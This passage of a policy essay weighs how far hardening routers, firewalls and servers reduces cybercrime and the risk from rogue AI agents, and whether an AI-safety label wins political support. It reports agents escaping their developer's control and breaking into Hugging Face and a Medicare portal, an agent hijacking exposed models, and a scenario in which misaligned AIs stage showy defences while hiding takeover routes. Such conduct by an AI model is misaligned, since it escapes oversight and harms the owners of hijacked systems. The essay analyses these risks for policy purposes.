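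Other evidence supports a higher figure. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that rogue agents could take over the internet, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026). Associated Press' *Worries About an AI Internet Takeover Gain New Urgency Among Doomsday Scenarios* (2026) reports that researchers increasingly find it plausible that an AI could break away and pursue its own agenda. If catastrophe comes from agents spreading across the internet, many of the machines they use will belong to third parties. *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a small criminal precedent, in which a malicious agent looked for exposed AI models to hijack for a cryptomining operation. If a criminal deployed it, the damage counts as ordinary crime, but an agent that nobody controlled could use the same exposed servers.

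The share of risk that requires hijacked machines could also rise because other defences improve. Suppose that 20 of every 100 units of risk require hijacked machines, and AI companies and cloud providers then halve the other 80. The total falls to 60, so the share rises from 20 to 33 per cent. Hardening would remove the same amount of risk as before, but a larger share of the total.

### How many attempts hardening would stop

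Security experts are more hopeful here than many people who worry about AI. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) reports experts' view that people can test AI models and largely control the risks with established cybersecurity and policy choices. That supports a figure towards the top of the range, or even above it. But those choices include much more than hardening, such as rules about what an agent may do.

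As AI gets better at finding flaws, the figure could rise or fall. Schneier (2026) wrote in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* that current models, including open-source ones, are getting very good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and that this matters for both attack and defence. Hardening stops more attempts if developers find the flaws before agents do and owners install the fixes promptly, and fewer otherwise.

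How much hardening helps probably depends most on the AI's ability. In a LessWrong forum discussion of Buterin's essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, agreed that protecting potential victims is better than hunting attackers when both are possible, but wrote that sometimes they aren't and that people should decide case by case (Kokotajlo, 2025, *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*). For example, societies deal with murder by catching murderers because they can't put everyone in body armour. He thought the world might tolerate some misaligned AIs as long as they weren't the most powerful ones. In the same discussion, Abram Demski argued that a misaligned superintelligence would probably find a better method of attack than any that people had prepared for. He also expected AIs to develop the defensive technology, and thought they could fail to produce whatever would stop them or produce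 a poor version.

Hardening's effect on the strongest agents matters most to the estimate because they could do the most harm. Suppose hardening stops 30 per cent of attempts by weaker agents but only 1 per cent of attempts by the strongest, which account for 90 per cent of the expected harm. Hardening would then prevent only 3.9 per cent of the expected harm. A laboratory test with today's models would produce a figure closer to 30 per cent, which would greatly overstate the protection against a catastrophe.

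Buterin, who is hopeful about computer security, replies that if 100 million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking at thousands of times human speed, can't produce code without serious flaws, then superintelligence is much weaker than AI 2027 assumes. This is a fair challenge to that scenario, but it concerns software that AI has rebuilt for security, and a company that installs its updates a few weeks sooner is still running the old software.

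### Why high stakes don't settle it

Removing a small share of a very large risk can be worth a lot. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an AI catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion a year, so removing 1 per cent of the risk is worth $100 million a year. At the ends of the range, 0.1 and 10 per cent, hardening would be worth $10 million or $1 billion a year. These figures are for hardening worldwide. A programme in one country would achieve less, because an agent can use machines in another.

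Hardening can therefore be worthwhile even though it removes only 1 per cent of the risk. People buy smoke alarms even though these don't protect against most causes of death.

But high stakes are a reason to spend more on AI safety in general. They can't show that hardening is among the best uses of that money, because they also raise the value of every other measure against the same risk. Suppose $100 million spent on hardening removes 0.1 per cent of the risk, and the same sum spent on monitoring agents inside AI companies removes 0.5 per cent. If the expected loss is $10 billion, hardening is worth $10 million and monitoring $50 million, so both are worth less than they cost. If the expected loss is $1 trillion, they are worth $1 billion and $5 billion. Both are then worth far more than they cost, but monitoring is still worth five times as much as hardening.

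Serious alternatives to hardening include controls inside AI companies and research into making the strongest models safe. Kokotajlo's view favours the research. Buterin wrote that if he thought liability rules were too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment. Hardening might delay an agent by days. But cutting computing power would be far harder to arrange, and nobody has compared the measures' risk reduction per dollar, so hardening could still rank well. Its supporters would have to make that comparison to show that it does.

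Hardening does have an unusual advantage because lower crime offsets part of its cost. In the middle estimate, urgent patching of edge devices roughly breaks even on ransomware alone, so society gets any AI safety benefit at roughly no net cost. But a charity that paid for the patching out of its AI safety budget wouldn't get its money back, because the savings would go to the companies that avoided ransomware. This is a good reason for those companies, their insurers or a government to pay instead.

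### Hardening that would have happened anyway

If companies harden their equipment because of crime, it will hinder rogue AI agents just as much as if they had done it for AI safety, but AI-safety effort will have added nothing. Regardless of concerns about superintelligence, European manufacturers will have to meet the main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act from December 2027, and insurers will keep pressing their customers to fix dangerous VPNs.

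Advocates can easily confuse how much hardening reduces AI risk with how much additional reduction comes from people promoting or paying for hardening because of AI. If hardening removes 1 per cent of the risk, and nine-tenths of that reduction would have happened anyway, AI-safety effort can remove at most 0.1 per cent of the risk.

The no-regret argument weakens the case for AI safety work on hardening, because the more clearly hardening is justified by lower crime, the more reason other people have to do it without help from anyone worried about AI. This is less of a problem where there is a market failure. For example, a household may never replace a hijacked TV box that harms only strangers, so outside pressure could make a real difference. Unfortunately, household devices are also the least useful equipment to a rogue agent.

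Getting hardening started earlier also counts as a contribution. Suppose a programme would reduce AI risk by an amount worth $100 million a year, and a $2 million campaign makes it 5 percentage points more likely that a government starts a year earlier. The expected gain is $5 million, so the campaign is worth its cost. That result depends on the 5-point estimate, and a campaigner will be tempted to claim credit for the full $100 million.

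AI-safety money would add more if it went to precautions that aren't worth taking for cybercrime alone. One example is an alarm that sounds when a file the size of a language model arrives on a server with large graphics processors. It does little against ransomware, so nobody is likely to install it just to reduce crime.

### A suspicious coincidence

Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited money, are wary of what they call "suspicious convergence". In the usual example, a man argues that giving to the opera is the best way to support the arts. When a friend says she cares more about human welfare, he concludes that giving to the opera is also the best way to improve that.

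The same measure could be the best against both crime and rogue AI agents, but this is unlikely. If there were 20 measures, and their rankings for crime and for AI safety were unrelated, the chance that the same one came top of both would be 1 in 20. The real chance is higher because criminals and rogue agents exploit some of the same flaws. But a measure designed to be the best against one danger usually gives up something against the other. Several other measures are also nearly as good as the best one against crime, and any of them might do more against rogue agents.

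It would be less surprising for hardening to be the best measure against both crime and rogue agents if there were only a few measures, if the rankings for the two problems matched very closely, or if one measure were far ahead of the rest. None of these seems true. Against crime, the alternatives include backups, bank payment checks, arrests and filtering by internet providers. Against rogue agents, they include monitoring, alignment research and limits on computing power. Hardening isn't clearly the best measure against crime either, since payment checks would probably prevent more fraud.

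Hardening can plausibly be good against crime and also of some use against rogue agents, since preventing one kind of break-in often hinders another. Calling it a top priority for AI safety is more questionable.

Having another reason to want secure software makes an advocate's judgement suspect, but it doesn't refute the argument. Buterin, who created Ethereum, describes better software and hardware security as very useful to cryptocurrency projects and as a defence against cyberattacks, possibly including those by superintelligent AI. He may well be right, and he knows the subject better than most. But he would have wanted secure software anyway, so his support is weaker evidence than the same conclusion from someone who started with a list of AI dangers and looked for the best answer to each.

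One way to check for overstatement is to see whether concern about AI changed the plan. Suppose an official planned to replace home routers before hearing of rogue agents, and now recommends replacing the same routers in the same order for the sake of AI safety. The official has added a reason for the plan without changing it.

### When ordinary progress gets called safety

AI researchers have met a similar problem in their own field. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the title word to mean presenting improvements in AI capabilities as advances in safety. The paper studies benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, and does not discuss routers or firewalls.

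"Safetywashing" first combined dozens of models' results on general tests, such as mathematics and reasoning, into one capabilities score for each model. It then calculated how closely results on various safety benchmarks followed that score. The correlation was 78.7 per cent for MT-Bench, a conversation test that developers use as a measure of alignment, and the paper counted anything below 40 per cent as low. A company could therefore improve its MT-Bench result by building a more capable model, and then advertise the result as progress on safety.

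Ren and colleagues argued that safety research should make models safer than they would have become through ordinary development. This counterfactual argument again applies fairly well to hardening. If a programme reports only the number of patched firewalls and the fall in ransomware claims, its results would look the same whether or not it did anything about rogue agents, and a funder would learn nothing from the AI safety label. It would be more useful to measure how long a test agent takes to get control of a server with large graphics processors before and after the programme.

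The analogy with developing more capable models is unfair to hardening in one respect. Those models can do more harm, so labelling their development as safety may hide a growing danger. A patched firewall is still useful if it is mislabelled, but the label misleads people about what the money achieved and may leave less for something better.

### False reassurance

Overstating hardening's contribution could do a lot of harm if a government came to believe it had dealt with the risk from AI. A minister under pressure to do something about AI might find a law on router security much easier to pass than rules for powerful AI companies. The law might reduce crime, and the minister could truthfully say that it also hindered rogue AI agents. Voters might then worry less about the agents running inside those companies.

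Kokotajlo described a darker version, in which a company's misaligned AIs could run plenty of showy defensive projects while leaving out the ones that would stop a takeover. Nobody could prove bad faith, because people would disagree about which projects mattered. He compared this with the way the public accepts "safetywashing and applause lights" from OpenAI today. Tom Davidson, another participant in the discussion, was more optimistic. He suggested asking human experts to list the 50 most promising defences and treating any good idea that the AI had missed as a warning sign. That would work only if the company made the effort, which Davidson thought unlikely.

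Advocates can answer that hardening is worth doing even if it won't stop every attack, and that they never said it was enough. Buterin didn't, and he also wants alignment research, more transparency from AI companies and slower progress towards superintelligence. He calls his own arguments speculative.

This is a good answer to the charge of dishonesty, but people can still feel falsely reassured by a measure that its advocates described accurately, especially once a headline has dropped the caveats. Even a little reassurance could cancel the benefit. If hardening removes 1 per cent of the risk and other planned measures would remove 20 per cent, a government that does 5 per cent less of those measures loses everything hardening gained. There is no good evidence on whether hardening has this effect.

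### A fair way to put it

An accurate description would give the reduction in crime first and limit the claim about AI to what hardening can do:

Securing company firewalls and servers reduces ordinary cybercrime. It would also slow some AI agents that tried to take over other people's machines, and limit the damage they could do. But it would do little about an agent running on its developer's computers or on rented ones, so AI companies still need strong controls of their own.

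For home routers and TV boxes, the sentence about AI agents should be weaker still, or be cut. An advocate who wants a number could say that hardening might remove about 1 per cent of serious AI risk, but should add that the inputs are guesses and the answer could be ten times higher or lower. A voter or donor learns little from the claim that hardening "helps protect us from rogue AI", because that is technically true of almost any security update.

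## Whether the AI-safety label wins political support

Advocates of the AI-safety label hope that fear of AI will get old equipment patched or replaced where concern about ordinary crime has not. The alarms of 2026 give some evidence on whether this political prediction is right.

### How a label could help or hurt

The label would help mainly by attracting attention. According to Nextgov's *AI advances are pushing governments to treat cyberattacks as routine*, Michael Duffy, the US federal government's acting chief information security officer, said that officials wrote most federal cybersecurity policies of the past decade after crises such as the breaches at the Office of Personnel Management and through SolarWinds software. A rogue AI agent on a government website gives a minister a reason to act this month, which steady losses from fraud and ransomware do not.

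The AI-safety label could also attract new funders. Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University argue in *Why blocking AI models won't stop the cyber threats they create* (CyberScoop, 2026) that AI companies have some incentive to pay for defence, because it improves their public image and protects software they rely on. People who would not campaign for router updates might also support them as protection against AI.

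The label could put off other people, including some who already want hardening. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Jonathon Ellison of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that "the immediate challenge is not runaway AI" (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). He was more worried about the old, badly secured technology that organisations already own. Ellison wants much the same work done as the advocates do, but he might take a programme less seriously if its main justification were superintelligence.

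The AI-safety label could also lose support for party-political reasons. On the same panel, Joseph Alm of the US Department of Homeland Security said the administration wanted to maintain "AI dominance", although with enough guardrails to avoid "immense danger". Cybersecurity Dive reported that the Trump administration had no interest in regulating what the most advanced models can do. Officials who take "AI safety" to mean restricting American AI companies might not support a patching programme that they would have backed as crime prevention.

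Hardening devices also takes longer than alarm usually lasts. The European Commission proposed the Cyber Resilience Act in September 2022, and its main obligations don't apply until December 2027. If a government justifies a five-year programme by the threat from AI agents, and two years pass without a serious incident, its finance ministry will find the programme easy to cut. A programme justified by cybercrime would be harder to cut, because ransomware attacks are unlikely to stop for that long.

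### What other justifications have produced

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States had passed a good deal of device-security law before anyone broke into a government website with an AI agent. The table lists the main measures and the chief reason officials gave for each. Earlier sections did not cover two of the American measures. The Secure Equipment Act of 2021 stops the communications regulator, the FCC, from approving new equipment from suppliers it lists as threats to national security, such as Huawei. In February 2026 CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to remove edge devices that their manufacturers no longer support, because state-backed hackers often break in through them.

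| Measure | Main reason given | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| EU Radio Equipment Directive rules | Harm to networks, loss of privacy, fraud | Manufacturers |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Cost of cyberattacks and cybercrime | Manufacturers |
| EU NIS 2 Directive | Keeping essential services running | Organisations in critical sectors |
| UK product security rules | Attacks on consumers and businesses | Manufacturers, importers and shops |
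| US IoT Cybersecurity Improvement Act (2020) | Security of the government's own systems | Federal agencies and, indirectly, their suppliers |
| US Secure Equipment Act (2021) | Foreign states | The FCC and listed suppliers |
| CISA order on unsupported edge devices (2026) | Foreign states | Federal civilian agencies |

Every measure in the table is binding, and none has AI as its main justification. In Europe, concerns about crime and service reliability were enough to get rules for almost every connected product. In the United States, Congress and federal agencies have acted mostly to protect the government itself or to keep out foreign suppliers.

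The reason for passing a law affects what the law requires. A law against cybercrime deals with how well a manufacturer secures a device, whereas the Secure Equipment Act deals with who made it. A router from an American company could therefore have a widely known default password and still satisfy the Act. A law motivated by fear of AI would probably have its own bias.

### What alarm about AI has produced

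Most of the AI-related measures of 2026 followed Anthropic's April release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic started Project Glasswing at the same time to let selected organisations use the model to find flaws in important software before attackers did. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. OpenAI has a similar scheme called Patch the Planet.

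Governments mostly gave advice. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned in a joint statement that AI could transform both attack and defence within months. They urged leaders to get basic security right and give their security staff authority and resources. Members of the US House of Representatives wrote to the federal government asking for better coordination on cyber risks. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan noted that the letter only made recommendations and that nobody yet knew whether any action would follow.

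Financial regulators went further. In a letter on 7 July, the European Central Bank (ECB) told important eurozone lenders to produce comprehensive action plans on AI-driven cyber risk by the end of October. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called this the most prescriptive response so far by any major central bank.

| 2026 measure | What it brought |
|---|---|
| Project Glasswing and Patch the Planet | Company money and access to AI models, all voluntary |
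| Five Eyes statement | Advice |
| Letter from members of Congress | Advice to the federal government |
| US executive order of June | A duty on the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for finding and patching flaws |
| Letters from New York's financial regulator | Advice, though its inspectors may check whether firms followed it |
| ECB letter | A deadline for banks to produce plans |

The ECB letter is the best example here of concern about AI leading to demands on equipment owners. But the ECB already supervised these banks and could press them to comply. Nobody has similar authority over a workshop with an old firewall, let alone a household with a hijacked TV box. The ECB also asked for plans, which banks can write without patching anything.

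Alarm about AI may have a larger effect through existing laws. NIS 2 requires organisations in critical sectors to take security measures that reflect the "state of the art", and British data protection law requires measures appropriate to the risk. The law firm Ropes & Gray expects British authorities to judge companies increasingly by what was technically possible at the time, including the use of defensive AI tools. If attackers can exploit a new flaw within hours, a company that takes a month to patch may find it harder to justify the delay after a breach, even though Parliament has passed no new law. This reasoning is plausible, though law firms have an interest in making legal risks sound urgent.

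Even if AI eventually leads to a device-security law, it is too early to expect one. Alarm about Mythos was only eight months old in December 2026, while the Cyber Resilience Act took about two years to get from proposal to adoption. The two tables therefore don't show that AI is less likely than crime to lead to laws.

These measures also can't easily be counted as successes for the AI-safety label, because most of them concern criminals or foreign governments using AI to attack more quickly, which counts as ordinary crime or espionage under the rule set out earlier. They suggest that mentioning AI adds urgency, but they provide little evidence about whether fear of rogue agents does. The break-ins of summer 2026 are a better test of that.

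### California sues the developer

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. He accused the company of misleading and endangering the public by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint states that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27.

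The suit relies on two general laws, neither written for AI. One prohibits unfair and deceptive business practices, and the other covers public nuisances, which interfere with rights that a whole community shares. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports Bonta's argument that OpenAI's conduct could put critical infrastructure and the public at risk. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

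Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, repay money it obtained improperly and surrender any profits from the alleged violations. He also asks for a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted each of the roughly 700 attacking agents as one violation, the penalties for the two defendants together would total $3.5 million, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total might be far larger if the court instead counted misleading statements to customers. Either way, the court's orders would probably matter more than the penalties.

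Bonta is not suing Hugging Face, although its weak security helped the agents. That is reasonable for a prosecutor, since Hugging Face was the victim, but it means the most prominent legal case about rogue agents will do nothing directly to harden anyone else's servers.

### Australia does both

Australia's response to the break-in at the Medicare statistics portal is more encouraging for advocates of hardening. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public about the breach on 24 September. Within a week, the government had ordered every department to replace old computer systems faster, starting with the most important, according to AAP's *AI breach prompts leaders to hit refresh on old tech* (2026). Departments have six months to list those systems, according to iTnews' *Home Affairs orders gov-wide 'legacy' system stocktake within six months*. The order was a direct response to a breach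 by an AI agent, and it placed a duty on the owner of the breached equipment.

The weakness was already known. In November 2025 the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cybersecurity agency, found that only 22 per cent of government bodies reached at least the third-best of its four security ratings. No such order followed for ten months, until a rogue agent prompted one within six days. This is probably the strongest evidence that the AI-safety label wins political support.

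Several things weaken it. The government already planned to finish a wider security overhaul by 2030, so the order mostly brought planned work forward. In the May budget, before the breach, ministers had set aside A$160 million for the security of Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. A stocktake also only produces a list, and somebody still has to pay for the replacements. A human hacker who got into a Medicare website might have provoked the same order, as the breaches Duffy mentioned did in the United States. If so, the embarrassment prompted the order, and the AI label added little.

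The order also applies only to the government, so Australian companies and households have no new duty to deal with their old equipment.

In the private sector, ministers focused on AI developers. The day after Albanese's announcement, the Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reported that new rules might force AI companies to report breaches by their products. In November the government announced an AI safety regulator. It would be able to penalise AI companies that break mandatory safety duties, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cybersecurity incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

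The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident. One is to consider a "failure to prevent" offence for a company that develops a model and doesn't take reasonable steps to stop it doing harm. Another, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". Accepting a recommendation to consider something commits the government to very little. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the published review sets no reporting rule or start date. The plans for developers are more ambitious than the order about old equipment, but the order took effect first.

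Blaming a rogue AI can also deflect criticism from the owner of a weak system. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said in November that the unpublished review showed Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections in place right now" and that Australians should feel enormous confidence. That is hard to reconcile with the 22 per cent figure, or with his own order to replace old systems. In its apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI offers to help strengthen the country's cyber defences, which may be useful but is voluntary.

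### Bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three major federal proposals: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None has become law. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. MONITOR would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. SAFE AI would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties.

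The duties Transformer describes fall on AI developers and the government. None resembles Buterin's suggestion to make the owners of hijacked equipment liable, and none would make a company patch its firewall.

Advocates predicted that concern about AI would also build support for hardening devices. In California and in Congress, that concern has so far led to proposals about AI companies, and only in Australia has it also extended to the owners of the equipment. The proposals about AI companies may well be good policy, since rogue agents can start inside their developers' own systems.

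### Why restricting AI companies is easier

Kapoor and Narayanan, whose earlier essay treated AI as a normal technology, argue in a 2026 essay that governments neglect resilience because it needs so many people to work together. Congress has to pass laws and allocate money. Agencies have to cooperate, build early warning systems and get information quickly to hospitals, schools and power companies, which then have to act on it. They write that the American government is bad at this kind of work because it has accumulated so many procedures and so many people who can block a decision.

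Restricting an AI company requires far fewer people to act than hardening connected devices does. The president can sometimes do it alone, for example by invoking the Defense Production Act, which gives the government emergency powers over industry. Restrictions are also easier to justify, because the burden falls mainly on the companies that create the risk. Kapoor and Narayanan call such measures "morally satisfying". Replacing an old firewall lacks that appeal because the potential victim pays for it.

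In 2026, the federal government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and revoked them within months, as Ji and Lohn recount. Meanwhile, it had cut resources at CISA, the agency that would normally help infrastructure owners patch their systems. Ji and Lohn argue that Glasswing and Patch the Planet are partly filling the gap. The companies behind those efforts can find flaws and write patches, but someone still has to install each patch in places like a water plant with few staff and no safe time to shut down.

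Kapoor and Narayanan make a similar complaint, calling Glasswing important but insufficient. They want AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses, and rewards for people who report flaws in products outside the technology industry. They don't estimate the cost of these measures, but expect them to be much less burdensome than preventing the spread of dangerous models.

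### Thompson's case for restrictions

Their essay is a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) praised their original essay as one of the wisest he had read about AI, then asked what would follow if it was wrong. He suggested that disagreements about AI policy mostly depend on whether people think AI is normal.

Thompson largely accepts that AI is changing jobs at an ordinary pace, but he is much more worried about its dangers, because new abilities emerge that even the developers did not expect. Kapoor and Narayanan quote his view that an abnormal technology calls for "extraordinary regulations that prevent private companies from selling their products and services". Defenders can't easily prepare for an ability that nobody knew a model had, so there is a case for delaying the model's release until someone has found out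 what it can do.

Kapoor and Narayanan object that holding models back will not work for long. Nuclear non-proliferation depended on enriched uranium being hard to obtain, and it still took a treaty, an inspection agency and decades of diplomacy. AI has no equivalent bottleneck. They estimate that freely downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones, so a government that wanted to keep dangerous abilities out of circulation would have to restrict those models too, then perhaps research and the movement of researchers. They ask supporters of restrictions where they would stop, and complain that Thompson leaves this vague.

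They also point to history. After internet worms did billions of dollars of damage and teenagers took down major websites, software companies improved their browsers and operating systems, tested code automatically and paid people to report flaws. Governments did not restrict access to computers. When automated tools became able to find flaws far faster than any person, anyone could download them for free, and defenders gained a great deal from them.

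The comparison works better for software companies than for most owners of equipment. A browser maker can run an automated testing tool and send the fix to a billion people overnight. A small hospital has no use for the tool and may not install the fix. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that such organisations are at real risk and that the change will not be smooth.

A few months' delay may also help more than Kapoor and Narayanan suggest. If restrictions kept a capable model from criminals for 90 days, and developers meanwhile used it to find flaws and publish patches, a company that took the median 43 days to patch could install the early patches before criminals had the model. Without hardening, the delay would achieve little. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge something similar when they say testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare, so the two sides are closer in practice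 than their essays suggest.

The AI-safety label most effectively persuades people who think AI is abnormally dangerous, but they are also the most likely to agree with Thompson that the government should restrict AI companies, and they may see a firewall programme as a distraction. People who think AI is a normal technology already have good reasons to support hardening without the label.

### Selling it as competition

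Besides crime and safety, advocates can appeal to national competitiveness. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, argues that resilience helps a country compete. He expects damaging AI incidents to become a normal part of life, like industrial accidents. The country that gains most from AI will then be the one with the largest benefits after subtracting the damage, which may not be the country that developed the best models first.

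Suppose two countries each gain $100 billion a year from advanced AI once they have it (all figures here are invented). The first starts two years earlier but loses $40 billion a year to accidents and attacks, so it nets $60 billion a year. The second loses only $10 billion a year, so it nets $90 billion. Six years after the first country starts, both have netted $360 billion in total, and the second is ahead from then on.

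This version might appeal to an administration that talks about AI dominance and dislikes talk of AI safety. It also gives a government a reason to protect its own companies even if it thinks catastrophe is far-fetched. But Jackson makes an argument about strategy and did not test whether it persuades anyone. The argument also applies to everything from backup power to staff training, so a minister could accept it without replacing any routers.

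### Does a second reason change people's minds?

Preventing climate change is a distant and disputed reason for climate policy, so climate researchers have tested arguments that add nearer benefits, such as jobs and cleaner air. Advocates of hardening want to do the reverse, adding the more distant danger from AI to the nearer benefit of less crime.

Bain and colleagues (2016), in *Co-benefits of addressing climate change can motivate action around the world*, asked 6,196 people in 24 countries what kind of society they thought would result from acting on climate change, and how willing they were to act. People who believed that action would bring economic and scientific progress tended to be more willing to act, as did people who believed it would make others more caring and moral. Each belief was about as closely linked to willingness as the belief that climate change was important, and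 the pattern also held among people who doubted that climate change was real.

A survey like this can't show that hearing about a benefit makes anyone more willing, because people who already like climate policy may believe more good things about it. If hearing about a benefit does have that effect, it would be promising for any policy with two justifications.

In *Simple reframing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy*, Bernauer and McGrath (2016) ran two survey experiments with 1,675 people in total. They compared the usual argument for climate policy, which is about climate risk, with other justifications, including new technology and jobs, better health and stronger communities. The other justifications did not reliably raise support. Bernauer and McGrath concluded that advocates might as well keep climate risk as the main argument.

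The experiment is better evidence than the survey on whether a label works, because Bernauer and McGrath controlled which message each person received. It may still have missed a small effect. An experiment needs about 1,600 people per message to have a good chance of detecting a rise in support from 50 to 55 per cent, and Bernauer and McGrath divided roughly that number among several messages. A five-point rise could decide a close vote, but it would not greatly change the politics of router security.

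Nobody appears to have published an experiment that compares crime and rogue AI as reasons for securing devices. The climate results are a weak guide, because adding a concrete benefit to a distant one may work better than adding a distant benefit to a concrete one. Public opposition is also a major obstacle to a carbon tax, but few voters object to secure routers, so there may be little public support left to gain. Getting a busy official to spend money on them is harder, and surveys of the public don't measure whether the label would help with that.

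A useful test would therefore give council officials or company managers a fixed budget to divide among a list of projects. Researchers could describe the same patching programme to a random half of them as crime prevention, and to the rest as protection against crime and rogue AI agents. If the second group gave the programme more money, the label would have increased support for it. The researchers should also check which other projects received less as a result, and ask again six months later in case the effect faded as news coverage declined.

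### What polls can show

Shortly before the 2026 midterm elections, most American adults thought AI was developing too fast (AP-NORC, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, October 2026). In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, about half of Republicans and about half of Democrats said they were more concerned than excited about the spread of AI in daily life. That survey preceded the break-ins, and opinion may have divided since, but it suggests that partisan hostility to the AI-safety label is a bigger risk among officials than among voters.

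People who are uneasy about AI don't necessarily support hardening. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast will most naturally want to slow it down, which again means rules for AI companies. To find out whether the label wins support for hardening, a pollster would have to ask about a specific programme with a price, such as $60 to replace an old router, and vary the reason given for it. If the pollster only asks whether people fear rogue AI, a large share will say yes, and an advocate could easily mistake that for a mandate to replace firewalls.

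## Whether the label shifts effort to the wrong equipment

Even if fear of AI leads a government to pay for hardening, the money could go to the wrong machines. A ransomware gang, a seller of access to home internet connections and an AI agent looking for somewhere to run would target different equipment.

### Ranking the equipment

The table ranks five kinds of equipment by the total harm done through each, with 1 being the most. The order is a judgement based on the evidence in earlier sections, and some neighbouring ranks could easily swap.

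| Equipment | Ransomware | DDoS attacks and fraud | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV boxes and cameras | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Home routers | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Company edge devices | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Ordinary servers | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Servers with graphics processors | 5 | 5 | 1 |

At-Bay and Sophos disagree about whether ransomware attackers get in more often through VPNs or through other exposed systems, so the top two places in the ranking are close. The bottom three hardly matter because so few attacks start there.

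TV boxes are the top priority for reducing DDoS attacks and fraud because they made up most of the devices in the botnets that police targeted in March 2026. For DDoS attacks alone, ordinary servers might be a higher priority than home routers, because so much attack traffic comes from cloud companies.

Servers with graphics processors are the first priority for hardening against AI agents because smaller devices can't run a capable model. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal used ordinary servers, and their models ran on OpenAI's computers. If future incidents are expected to look like those, ordinary servers are the higher priority.

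The ransomware and AI columns are mostly similar if graphics servers are left out, since both rank company equipment above household equipment. A programme to secure firewalls and exposed servers would therefore change little if its managers started to plan for AI agents. The largest changes in rank are for TV boxes, which fall from first place to last, and graphics servers, which rise from last to first.

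Moving money away from TV boxes might not be a mistake. In the earlier estimates, replacing old household devices in bulk cost far more than it saved, so the money would probably prevent more crime elsewhere. A worse outcome would be an official winning funds by warning about rogue AI and then spending them on home routers, which would prevent little crime for the money and do almost nothing about AI agents.

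Taking money from firewalls has a clearer cost. Urgent patching roughly paid for itself in the middle estimate, so moving $10 million from it to graphics servers would add about $10 million in ransomware losses. If the expected loss from an AI catastrophe is $10 billion a year, as in an earlier example, the work on graphics servers would have to remove an extra 0.1 per cent of that risk to offset those losses. It might well do so, but nobody has measured how much it would remove.

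### An incentive worth half a cent

A law's goal also affects which precautions it encourages. Under Buterin's proposal, owners would pay only if an AI took over their equipment during a catastrophe. If a household had a 1-in-10-million chance each year of owing $50,000 (both figures are invented), its expected cost would be half a cent a year.

Suppose the law instead charges owners $200 when somebody uses their router for ordinary crime, and the chance of this is 1 in 50 each year. The expected cost is $4 a year. Taking a precaution that costs $2 a year and always works would leave the household $2 a year better off under this law, but almost $2 a year worse off under Buterin's rule.

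Buterin's rule would justify the precaution only if the chance of liability were 400 times higher, at 1 in 25,000, or if the household owed $20 million, which it couldn't pay. The law against ordinary crime would also give some protection against rogue agents.

Supporters of the proposal can reply that it is mainly meant for large owners. A cloud company with a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of owing $1 billion has an expected annual cost of $100,000, which would justify spending on some serious precautions. The rule would therefore most affect owners of graphics servers, which is sensible if the goal is to stop AI agents, but it would do much less about small companies' firewalls.

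Large owners might still help small ones indirectly. Buterin argues that although some users of AI are too poor to be worth suing, a developer's average customer isn't, so developers would still have to build products that keep their customers from being sued. Similarly, if banks started to demand safer firewalls, a workshop that bought the same model would benefit. This probably wouldn't work for TV boxes, because banks buy few of them.

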